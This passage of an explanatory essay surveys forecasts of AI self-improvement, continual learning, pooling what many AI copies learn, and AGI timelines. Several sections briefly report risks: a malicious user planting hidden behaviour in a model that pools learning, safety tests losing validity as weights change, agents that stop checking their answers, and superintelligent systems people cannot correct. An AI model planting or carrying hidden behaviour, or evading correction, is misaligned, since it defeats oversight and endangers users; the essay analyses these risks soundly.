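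When Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling time into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, its estimate of the chance that better taste alone would lead to runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that taste improves as fast in large-scale research as it did on their small problems.

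### What a time horizon measures

METR also measures how long a task AI models can complete by timing skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then giving the same tasks to the models. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

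At that rate, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in 22 months. AI could then complete many large projects alone, and the trend is good evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research. But Ord argues that even an infinite time horizon would not show that AI was more intelligent than people.

To see why, suppose a model has about a 2.5% chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. It then gets through 27 hours half the time. Halving the chance of a mistake doubles this horizon. If the chance falls to zero, the horizon becomes infinite, but this only means that the model always succeeds at these tasks, just as a pocket calculator has a practically infinite time horizon at addition.

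Skilled people can complete METR's tasks, so a model that never failed at them would be an extremely reliable worker. It might still be poor at learning on the job, learning from few examples or thinking of new ideas. Two models with infinite horizons could also differ greatly in ability, because one might solve much harder problems with much less computing power. To show that AI is above human level, researchers need tasks that people fail at, such as open problems in mathematics.

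A similar doubt applies to the growth equation. Ord points out that even unlimited computing power and efficiency might not make today's kind of AI good at work whose quality nobody can check automatically. Recent progress fits this worry. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

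### Newport's case

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, thinks companies avoid the problem of how to build superintelligent machines by claiming that their models will work it out for themselves. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) argues that "we have no idea how to create such machines" and don't even know whether they are possible. If they are, he thinks they are many important inventions away, and larger language models won't be nearly enough. He calls the claim that models will find the answer a trope from the 1960s that lets people skip the technical details.

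Much of this is right. Nobody has published a design for a superintelligence, and no experiment has shown that today's methods lead to one. The speed-up at Anthropic was on well-specified tasks, and the lack of original ideas in TasteVal fits his view that important inventions are missing.

For recursive self-improvement, AI has to keep finding the next improvement, but nobody has to know the design in advance. When Good wrote in 1965, nobody could check whether a machine could find such improvements. Now METR has estimated how much AI speeds up the work of improving AI, and Jaffe and Sherburn have found a model that chooses experiments more efficiently than the experts they hired. It is no longer fair to describe recursive self-improvement as only a trope.

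Newport's argument therefore also depends on AI being unable to make the missing inventions. The new algorithm for 3-SAT is evidence against this, since a Claude model found its core without human input after specialists had missed it for 27 years. But a computer could check that result, whereas testing an idea for a new kind of AI may require an expensive training run. AI could therefore be much less inventive where ideas are harder to check.

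The next few years should provide a better test than any argument so far. If Anthropic's progress settles at two or three times its old rate once AI does nearly all the research, Davidson's one-off gain will have been the only effect, and the inventions Newport describes may still be missing. If progress reaches ten times the old rate while computing power grows no faster than before, it will be hard to argue that the models can't work out how to improve AI by themselves.

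## What continual learning would change under each answer

Companies improve AI mainly by training a new model to replace the old one. Continual learning would also let a model already in use improve by doing its work. How much it could improve depends on how far AI can surpass human ability.

### What models do instead of learning on the job

A model's parameters, or weights, stay frozen after release. Anything it learns during a session has to fit into its context window, the text it can use at one time. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* puts a window of 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at about 300 pages, and some windows now hold more than a million tokens. Models learn well inside the window, where a few examples can teach them a new notation or writing style, but they lose what they learned when the session ends.

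Developers have several ways around this. An agent can write notes and read them at the start of the next session. Software can search a store of documents and paste the relevant ones into the window. When the window fills, the model can compress hours of work into a summary of a few thousand tokens and continue from there. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes coding agents that turn feedback into written instructions for a type of problem, then load them when a similar problem comes up.

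Companies also retrain models on newer data from time to time, or add a small set of trainable weights on top of the frozen ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares these added weights to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can make small changes but can't turn it into a motorcycle repair manual.

### Why changing the weights is hard

New learning can overwrite old learning. For example, a tiny model might predict a parcel's delivery time in days by adding one weight if the parcel is heavy and another if it is going abroad. Both weights are 3, so the model correctly predicts 6 days for heavy parcels going abroad. Then someone trains it on heavy domestic parcels, which take 2 days. Training lowers the first weight to 2 and leaves the second alone, since none of the new parcels go abroad. The model now gets the domestic parcels right but predicts 5 days for heavy parcels going abroad,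 which still take 6.

Weights of 2 and 4 would have been right for both. The model had enough capacity, but training on the new parcels alone did not move its weights toward those values. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) says researchers noticed this problem in neural networks in 1989 and call it catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones, which takes a lot of computation when the old examples are most of the internet.

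Researchers disagree about how serious forgetting still is. Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more. Andrew Lampinen argues the opposite in Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, citing work in which larger models forgot less, especially after broad initial training. He points out that companies already train language models in several stages on very different data, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before. That is a good argument, but companies choose the data and the order of those stages carefully, and a model learning on the job would have to learn from whatever it encountered, in whatever order.

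After a lot of training on earlier tasks, a network may also learn new ones more slowly or less well, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Lampinen thinks standard training techniques substantially reduce this problem too. He is more concerned that language models get too little help from what they already know. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may then understand the old ones better, but models do this much less reliably.

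A model learning on the job would also have few examples to learn from. An employee may change how they work after one remark from a manager, while a model usually needs many attempts, each with a clear score. Employees can also often recognize when something went badly without being told. Models are worse at judging their own work, and training on a mistaken judgement makes them more likely to repeat the mistake.

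Even a method that solved all these problems would be awkward to run. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that developers can delete a bad note but can't reliably undo a bad update to the weights.

### The state of the research in late 2026

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much leading models improve with experience. In one of its six tests, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. A model that works this out early can answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through, the researchers change the database, so some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

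They ran each system with its history and again with a fresh start for every problem, and calculated

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with history} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}$$

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it gains 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The best system in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window, gained 25.4%. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%, and a more elaborate memory system gained only 8.6%, although it cost more to run than any other. Even a perfect learner would fall short of 100%, because it has to discover the database's quirks before it can use them. But the models also made avoidable errors, such as acting on an early wrong guess after feedback had contradicted it. The test dates from June, and newer models may do better.

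Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared learning through context with learning through weights. They gave a small open model 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing one software project, and let it learn from its own attempts. These are the best results for each method:

| What changes with experience | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
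| Weights only | 37.0% |
| Context only | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

Keeping past attempts in the context helped most. Also training the weights added 2.2 points, which is not much larger than the margin of error, but it helped with all four ways of managing the context that the researchers tried. On the database tasks, having past attempts in the context led the model to increasingly submit answers without first running a query to check them. Training the weights brought much of the checking back.

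Whether changing a model's weights works better than learning in context may depend on the task. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) found that on an adversarial task, changing the weights worked better, caused less forgetting and helped more with later problems.

Networks designed to keep changing while in use are at an early stage. Google's Hope, one such network, has some parts that update quickly and others that update slowly. In one experiment, researchers had models learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model lost the first when it learned the second, while a version with Hope's memory kept nearly all of it. But the largest model the researchers built entirely on this design had 1.3 billion weights, a tiny fraction of what leading models are thought to have. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) let a model with 27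 billion weights edit them directly, without training, and the model's accuracy on new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points.

Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Nothing published by early December looks like such a solution. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in late November that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor".

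### Patel's case that whole jobs need it

Patel had made the argument behind that remark in a June 2025 essay on his site, Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten, but their failure to improve bothered him more than the score. If he rewrote a model's first few paragraphs, its later suggestions in the same session got better, but the improvement was gone by the next session. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked.

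He compares the models' situation to a way of teaching the saxophone in which each student has to leave after making a mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has never held a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. However good the notes get, no student will play well on the first attempt.

Patel concluded that if AI progress had stopped that month, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared, because models could do many of the tasks in a job but couldn't get better at the job with experience. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. He later moved his forecasts forward in a November 2026 essay.

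The saxophone is a slightly unfair example because playing one is a physical skill that nobody can put fully into words, whereas much office work already consists of words. A language model is also more like a professional musician who has never met the band than like a beginner. Good notes might be enough for that musician to fill in for one night. They would be less useful for conveying an unwritten sense of what the band's audience enjoys, which is closer to what Patel wanted from an editor.

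Patel also argued that an AI able to learn on the job "might functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly", even with no further progress in algorithms. When a person learns a job, only that person improves, but copies of an AI working in thousands of different jobs could pool what they learned, so that one AI would in effect be learning every job at once.

### Merging what the copies learn

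That requires combining the copies' experience. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Patel admits that merging many separately updated models "may be technically more challenging" than updating one customer's model. He expects researchers to solve this too, but doesn't say how.

The parcel model shows why it is difficult to combine what different copies learn. Suppose two copies start with both weights at 3. One learns from heavy domestic parcels and lowers its first weight to 2. The other learns from light parcels going abroad and raises its second weight to 4. Averaging the two copies gives weights of 2.5 and 3.5, so the merged model keeps only half of each change. With 100,000 copies, averaging would almost erase anything that only one of them had learned.

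Adding up the changes instead gives 2 and 4, the correct weights. But if both copies had learned about heavy parcels at home, adding their changes would lower the first weight to 1, and the model would be wrong again. A real merging method has to distinguish shared lessons from separate ones across billions of weights that all affect one another.

Instead of merging weights, a company could collect the records of every copy's work and train one central model on them. This is close to ordinary retraining, with its costs and risk of forgetting. Written notes are even easier to combine. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested agents with frozen weights and an external memory of past results and corrections. One model succeeded 2.6 times as often as a version with a fixed document store, and one model's stored memory also helped a different model. Pooling has therefore begun in a modest form, but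 only for lessons that can be written as text.

Patel also predicts that AI systems will become more diverse, because they will have different experiences, but that the leading company will pull further ahead, because more customers will give its model more to learn from. The second effect should be stronger if merging works well, since everyone's experience ends up in the same model. If merging works badly, there could be thousands of differently trained specialists and no single system that knows every job.

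### Lambert's reply

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied in his newsletter, Interconnects, to Patel's 2025 essay. He thinks AI will learn continually, but not as people do, and that trying to make it more human is a distraction. Engineers got from the Wright brothers' plane to the Boeing 737 without copying birds. He considers continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem" and thinks the solution is to give models far more context and computing power.

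Lambert points out that hardly anyone has given a model all the relevant information about their job. He had never given one everything he had published in his newsletter, though it came to an estimated 500,000 tokens and would fit into an existing context window. He expected systems that manage such information better in 2026, and learning that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027. *When Memories Get Good* makes a similar forecast, on the grounds that companies already train models to write summaries for their own later use.

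The research so far favours Lambert's method over the alternatives. A plain history in the context window worked better than the memory systems in Asawa and colleagues' tests, and putting information in the context worked better than training it into the weights in most of Mirtaheri and colleagues' tests. But a gain of about 25% falls far short of Lambert's promise of something indistinguishable from continual learning.

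Lambert also expects less than Patel does from continual learning, even if it succeeds. He writes that this sort may not bring the raw intelligence and autonomy that company leaders call superintelligence. A model with perfect notes about a newsletter would be an excellent co-editor, but its reasoning ability would still be what its training had given it. It would need further training to gain new and much harder skills, such as original research in biology.

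### Greenblatt's arithmetic

In a comment on Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of it but thought that ordinary reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a good result, could come to resemble human learning. He wrote that models lack the ability to judge their own work reliably and to learn a lot from each example. Models differ from humans only in degree on these abilities, and they are improving at both.

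He then compared the computation in a human lifetime with the computation in training a model. He put a lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations and expected training runs of 10²⁷ soon:

$$\frac{10^{27}}{3 \times 10^{23}} \approx 3{,}300 \text{ lifetimes}$$

If an AI system learned as much from each experience as a very able person while using no more computation than a brain, one training run could give it thousands of lifetimes of learning. Greenblatt thinks it would become vastly superhuman almost at once. So anyone who imagines AI that learns like a person but stays near the human level for years has to assume that it either learns less from each experience or needs much more computation for each one.

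The training figure now looks high. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is at most about 330 lifetimes. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest models may have used more.

The figure of 3 × 10²³ operations for a lifetime matters even more. Spread over 30 years, or about a billion seconds, it comes to 3 × 10¹⁴ a second, near the low end of the estimates in Bostrom's 1998 paper. At Bostrom's upper estimate of 10¹⁷ a second, 30 years would take 10²⁶ operations, and McCandlish's figure would cover at most one lifetime. Greenblatt's conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that matching the brain takes fairly little computation.

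It also depends on skill not reaching its limit near the human level. If three thousand lifetimes of practice make a surgeon only slightly better than one lifetime does, the extra computation would produce a system that can do many jobs, each about as well as a very good human.

### 100,000 copies, with and without a ceiling

An invented example shows how much the ceiling matters. Suppose a company puts 100,000 copies of an AI system to work in the same kind of job for a year, and then pools everything they have learned. Assume that errors fall by 20% every time the amount of experience doubles. If a worker with one year's experience makes 100 errors in some period, a system with *n* years' experience makes

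$$100 \times 0.8^{\log_2 n}$$

Going from one year to 100,000 years takes 16.6 doublings, so errors fall to about 2.5. Now suppose performance has a ceiling, and nobody can make fewer than 50 errors because those 50 come from bad luck or missing information.

| Years of pooled experience | Errors with no ceiling | Errors with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 |
| 8 | 51 | 51 |
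| 40 | 30 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 50 |

With no ceiling, the pooled system becomes far better than any employee could, making about a twelfth as many errors as a person who has learned along the same curve for a 40-year career. With the ceiling, it performs like a competent employee with about nine years in the job. Nine copies would have been enough to reach that level, so the other 99,991 don't improve the quality of the work.

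Without a ceiling, errors still fall substantially if pooling is inefficient or improvement is slower. If 99% of the experience is lost or repeats what other copies have learned, the system still has 1,000 useful years of experience and makes 11 errors. If errors fall by only 10% per doubling of experience, the system makes 17 errors after 100,000 years. But if merging fails completely, every copy still makes 100 errors, whatever the ceiling.

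The example also assumes that 100,000 copies can find 100,000 years' worth of different things to learn from. Customer service could easily supply that much, but drug development couldn't, because only so many clinical trials are run each year.

Even if performance in every job has a ceiling, a system that pooled experience across jobs would be new, because no person has nine years' experience in each of a thousand professions. A single system with all that experience would still not meet Google DeepMind's standard for superintelligence, but many such systems working together might.

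### Jobs, suppliers and safety tests

Under either answer, an AI system doesn't need to beat the best expert in the world for an employer to use it in place of a new recruit. In the example with the ceiling, the pooled system makes half as many errors as a worker with a year's experience, and the company can run another copy whenever it has the computing power. A ceiling would protect the standing of the best workers, since no machine would outperform them, but it wouldn't necessarily protect their pay.

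Continual learning could also tie customers to one supplier. A programmer can now start a project with one company's model and finish it with another's. Patel argues that once a model has spent months learning how an organisation works, changing supplier will be like dismissing an experienced employee and training a new one, so suppliers will be able to charge much more. He expects suppliers to offer discounts to customers who let the model train on their work, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those who refuse.

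The ceiling affects how long this advantage lasts. Suppose a rival has only 1,000 copies at work. Without a ceiling, the rival makes 11 errors to the leader's 2.5, so customers have a lasting reason to stay with the leader. With the ceiling, both make 50. A customer who switched to a new system and ran 100 pooled copies of it would reach the ceiling on general skill at the job in about a month. The new system would still have to learn the customer's habits and preferences.

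Customers could switch models more easily if the learning stayed in written form, since the stored experience in *Learning on the Job* worked with more than one model. Changes to the weights are much harder to take elsewhere. Customized weights are also expensive for a small customer to run, because chips work efficiently when they answer thousands of requests with the same weights at once. Patel estimates that running a personal set of weights for one person might be a hundred times less efficient, while a large company could generate enough requests to avoid that loss.

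Safety testing would also have to change. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the present sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The evaluation is informative because people use the same model that was tested. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, warned that if the weights kept changing, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore". New training could make a model forget its safety training as easily as anything else it had learned. Patel adds that if a company pools what its model learns from all its users, one malicious user could try to plant hidden behaviour that reaches everyone.

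Part of this problem already exists. The agents in *Learning on the Job* improved greatly while their weights stayed frozen, so a test of the model without its memory would have underestimated what it could do after some use.

Patel suggests replacing the single check before release with monthly or quarterly inspections. If a company updated its model every day, a quarterly inspection would cover about one version in 90. In the example, 100,000 copies would gather 25,000 years of new experience between inspections. Once the model had reached a ceiling, that experience would not make it more capable, but it could still change its behavior.

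## What AGI timelines mean under each answer

How much the date of AGI matters depends on how far AI can advance afterwards. It also depends on which milestone is being forecast, because the best-known forecasts predict different ones.

### What each forecast is a forecast of

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI", which can do the mental tasks most people typically do | 65% chance before 2028 |
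| Demis Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years from October 2026 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
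| Panel of experts | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens this century |
| Panel of superforecasters | The same | Median of 2047, if it happens this century |

Legg and Hassabis co-founded the company that became Google DeepMind, and their forecasts look similar, but Legg's is for a much lower milestone. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes his scale, from minimal AGI through full AGI to superintelligence. Full AGI covers everything human minds can do, including devising scientific theories and composing symphonies, and Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. Digg reported in November that he had raised his estimate for minimal AGI from 50% to a provisional 65%. If minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027 and the three-to-six-year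 gap still holds, full AGI follows between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033.

Hassabis is forecasting something close to full AGI. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes his proposed test, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. His range ends in October 2029, about a year before the earliest date Legg's figures give for full AGI, so Hassabis is the more optimistic of the two, although Legg's forecast sounds bolder.

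Legg sets a demanding standard even for minimal AGI. The system must pass tests of all the typical tasks, and then teams with full access must search for months without finding a weak point. A system with a blind spot like KataGo's would not qualify.

Earlier this year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but progress in mathematics changed his mind. Mathematicians want proofs mainly for the understanding they bring, while AI companies mainly want whatever improves their models, whether or not anyone understands why. Patel therefore thinks that AI's skill at working through well-defined problems will be more useful in AI research than in mathematics. He calls the AI he expects by 2030 superintelligence, but DeepMind's report would place AI that only equals the best expert in each field between AGI and superintelligence.

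Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, and Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagree mainly about whether AI can keep speeding up AI research on a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they agreed on more than he had expected. For example, both think even Erdil's 20% is high enough for society to need a proper plan. Erdil's date of 2040 is for a different event, full automation. If that includes physical jobs, it requires capable robots as well as AGI and could come years later.

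The panels' dates need the most care. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median superforecaster gave the milestone an 80% chance of happening. The date of 2047 assumes it does happen, so the chance of reaching it by 2047 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The milestone is also far above AGI, since an AI could match the median person at most mental work and still be worse at law than nine out of ten lawyers.

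The panels may also be too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that what leaders predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months. Multiplying Hassabis's two to three years by the same factor of one to three gives a range from late 2028 to late 2035. But most of the progress that exceeded forecasts was on tests with checkable answers, and forecasters could underestimate progress on those tests and still be right about whole occupations. Patel himself says that today's AI is worse than people at almost everything.

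Some forecasters prefer a narrower milestone. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) uses the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. FutureSearch put different forecasters' dates on one chart using a shared definition, AI that can do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people, but acknowledged that it fit some of the forecasts only loosely. Such a chart can show whether one person's forecast is changing, but it is a poor way to compare people who mean different things by AGI.

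### AGI in 2030, with and without a ceiling

Suppose AGI arrives at the start of 2030 and ability levels off near the human level. Employers could then begin to use AI for most office work. Someone who starts a four-year accountancy degree in 2027 would graduate into that labour market in 2031. If AGI came in 2040, the same person would have nine years in the profession first. Governments that depend on taxing wages also need to know the date, but they can correct a bad forecast afterwards. If AGI comes two years earlier than forecast and unemployment jumps, a government can extend benefits the next year, and AI will still be about as capable as when it arrived.

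If there is no ceiling, an AGI date of 2030 also helps predict when AI will reach a level that no person or organisation can match. The time left to prepare is the time until AGI plus the time from AGI to that level. If the second step takes one year, AGI in 2030 leaves four years to prepare, and AGI in 2028 leaves two. If the second step takes ten years, the same change shortens the preparation time from 13 years to 11. The date of AGI therefore matters most to people who expect the second step to be short. Patel is one of them, since he expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, or about six years' worth.

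Much of the preparation has to happen before superintelligence is built, because people may be unable to correct a system that can out-think them. Developers need ways to test what such a system will do, and governments may need agreements with one another. Kokotajlo and Erdil both think the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty. Treaties can be slow, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons opened for signature only in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bomb.

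### What an extra year is worth

Most people are unsure which answer is right, so they have to weigh each by the probability they give it. As an invented example, suppose that if AGI leads to superintelligence, one more year of preparation lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that year saves 80 million lives on average. Suppose also that each year without AGI delays better medicine, and that three million people die as a result, about 5% of the world's deaths in a year.

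| Credence in superintelligence | Lives saved by preparing | Lives lost by waiting | Net value of an extra year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 3 million | −3 million |
| 10% | 8 million | 3 million | +5 million |
| 50% | 40 million | 3 million | +37 million |

In this example, someone who is sure that AI has a human-level ceiling should want AGI as soon as possible. An extra year before AGI becomes worth having once the credence that AI can exceed human level passes 3.75%. At 10% the year is already well worth having, and at 50% it is worth about seven times as much. So two people who both expect AGI in 2030 can disagree far more about how much that date matters than two people who share a credence but expect AGI a year or two apart.

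The example depends mostly on the assumption that a year of preparation lowers the risk by one percentage point, and nobody knows the real figure. If a year lowers it by only a tenth of a point, perhaps because companies and governments waste most of that time, an extra year loses 2.2 million lives on net at 10% credence and saves only one million at 50%. Waiting would also lose more lives if superintelligence were much better at medicine than AGI. If a year's delay lost 20 million lives in that case, the net savings under the original one-point assumption would fall to 3.3 million lives at 10% credence and 28.5 million at 50%. The example also leaves out the effects on jobs and incomes, which would matter under both answers.

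### If AI spreads slowly

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AGI is not a milestone, because no level of ability changes society on the day AI reaches it. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but took time to spread. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electricity did not make American factories much more productive until around the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt them around electric motors.

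If AI spreads like that, the date of AGI will be hard to identify from employment figures. Suppose that each year after AGI arrives, employers give AI 5% of the jobs it could do that people still hold. After one year AI would have 5% of the jobs it could do, after five years 23% and after ten years 40%. It would help a worker more to know whether the rate was 5% or 20% than whether AGI would come in 2029 or 2031.

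In November, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their view with Rishi Bommasani and announced a research organisation, STABL, to work on it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort opinions on a chart by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. They think too many people do only one of these. Some people, including company leaders and critics whose main plan is to slow AI down, expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. Others treat existing professions and rules as fixed and try to make AI fit them, for example by resisting self-driving cars even though these are safer than human drivers.

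The three authors want to study the obstacles and then reduce them. In medicine, for example, one side says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and the other replies that clinical trials take years. The authors agree with the reply, but they then ask whether computer simulations or better regulation could make testing faster.

Slow adoption is a good reason to care less about the date of AGI if ability has a ceiling, but a weaker one if it doesn't. An intelligence explosion needs fast adoption only at the company that makes the AI, even if hospitals and law firms adopt it slowly. AI companies have adopted their own systems very fast. Patel cites OpenAI's figures for the tenth of its researchers who use AI most, whose use of internal coding agents rose from about $1,000 a day in early summer to more than $7,000 by late August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more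 than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

Kapoor and colleagues plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement to get early warning of its effects, so they do think some thresholds are worth watching for. They doubt whether the usual tests measure this progress, because most use tasks whose results are easy to check. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. If agents begin to pass that test, the slow spread of AI through the rest of the economy will be much less reassuring.

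### Many workers instead of one genius

Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu hold that the number of AI workers matters more than how clever the best one is. An economy depends on a lot of ordinary work, and a city short of accountants gains more from a thousand competent ones than from a single brilliant one. If Erdil and Besiroglu are right, AGI could transform the economy even if no AI becomes more intelligent than a person.

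The number of AI workers could grow quickly. Suppose companies can afford to run a million human-level AI workers in 2030 and never raise their budgets. If costs fall fourfold a year, as DeepMind's report estimated, they could run four million in 2031, 16 million in 2032 and about 4.1 billion in 2036, more than the number of people who now have jobs. At the 25-fold yearly growth the report also cites, the total would pass the human workforce by 2033.

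These workers would still run into the obstacles that Kapoor and colleagues describe, and there might not be enough useful work for four billion of them. But the example suggests that even if there is a ceiling, AGI would affect more than the labour market. A world with as many artificial workers as human ones would have new military and political problems, since a government could staff a police force or an army's planning offices without persuading anyone to join.

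Running many copies also makes the two answers harder to separate, because enough expert-level copies might together meet DeepMind's definition of superintelligence even if no single copy could. The relevant date would then be when AI matches experts, as in Patel's forecast or the panels', since Legg's minimal AGI could arrive well before AI is that capable. The credence used in the table above should also cover any superintelligence, including one made up of human-level parts. Someone who gives a machine far beyond Einstein only a 10% chance may have to give this broader possibility a higher one.

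### Danger before AGI

A catastrophe may not require general intelligence. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, contrasts superintelligence with "savants", programs that greatly exceed human ability in only one or a few fields, such as predicting how proteins fold. He argues that a mind can do harm only through something it controls, such as weapons, laboratories or words. People already control things that could end civilisation, and savant software makes those people more capable. Since a superintelligence has to be good at biotechnology along with everything else, software that is good at biotechnology alone should come first.

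Sotos puts numbers on the added risk. Suppose *N* people are each able to end civilisation, and each has a probability *P* of doing so in any year. Civilisation survives *T* years with probability (1 − *P*) raised to the power *NT*. Setting that to one half gives the median survival time:

$$T = \frac{\ln 0.5}{N \ln(1 - P)}$$

If there are 3,000 such people and *P* is one in a million, the median is 231 years. Adding one more person, or a superintelligence no more dangerous than one person, shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 people, the median is 23 years, and adding one more shortens it by less than seven hours.

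The conclusion depends almost entirely on how dangerous the superintelligence is. Sotos also considers one with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which he regards as a generous assumption and equates to about 50,000 more of these people. Adding it to the original 3,000 people in his formula cuts the median from 231 years to about 13. He replies that 50,000 people with the necessary ability are likelier to appear, and sooner, than software whose goal is to kill everyone. But even if those people already existed, adding the superintelligence would halve the median from 14 years to seven, so by his own formula a very dangerous superintelligence would matter a great deal.

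Sotos makes a stronger point about timing, which is that the danger can begin before AGI, so the dangers from narrower abilities need their own forecasts. The distinction between savants and general systems has become less clear since 2021, because a general-purpose Claude model found the weakness in HAWK, and other Claude models designed protein binders. But none of these models had to reach AGI first. Sotos also recommends precautions that would be useful under either answer, such as better protection for the computer systems that supply food, water and power. Even a superintelligence would need time to build equipment it did not already have, so limiting what it can access could help.

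### Williams on speed and direction

The philosopher Dan Williams doubts that superintelligence is imminent, but he thinks the best arguments against it prove less than many sceptics suppose. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) divides the view he doubts into three predictions: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than people, and those systems will then rapidly transform the world. Each prediction combines a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale. Williams argues that the strongest objections leave the direction intact and show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and change more gradual.

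This fairly describes most of the objections in this section. Erdil gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 a 20% chance instead of 50%, and Kapoor and his co-authors expect AI to keep improving quickly and to be transformative. But Hoel thinks true superintelligence is impossible, and Landgrebe and Smith say AGI is impossible, so they do dispute the direction. Williams would not count their arguments among the strongest, and the results in mathematics partly support that judgement.

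Agreement about direction is of little use by itself, though. Astronomers agree that the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, but people don't plan around it. What people should do about superintelligence depends on whether it is three years away or three hundred, and Williams says that kind of question remains open.

But the forecasters in the table differ only by decades. Even the superforecasters' median of 2047, which is for a milestone short of superintelligence, falls within the working lives of today's students. Superforecasters have also badly underestimated the speed of AI progress before. In a 2022 tournament that Williams cites, a group of them gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached one in July 2025. Williams concludes that sceptics have to accept that the people they disagree with may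 be right, and that this should weigh heavily in collective decisions. In the invented example, a sceptic who gave superintelligence only a 5% chance would still gain from an extra year to prepare.
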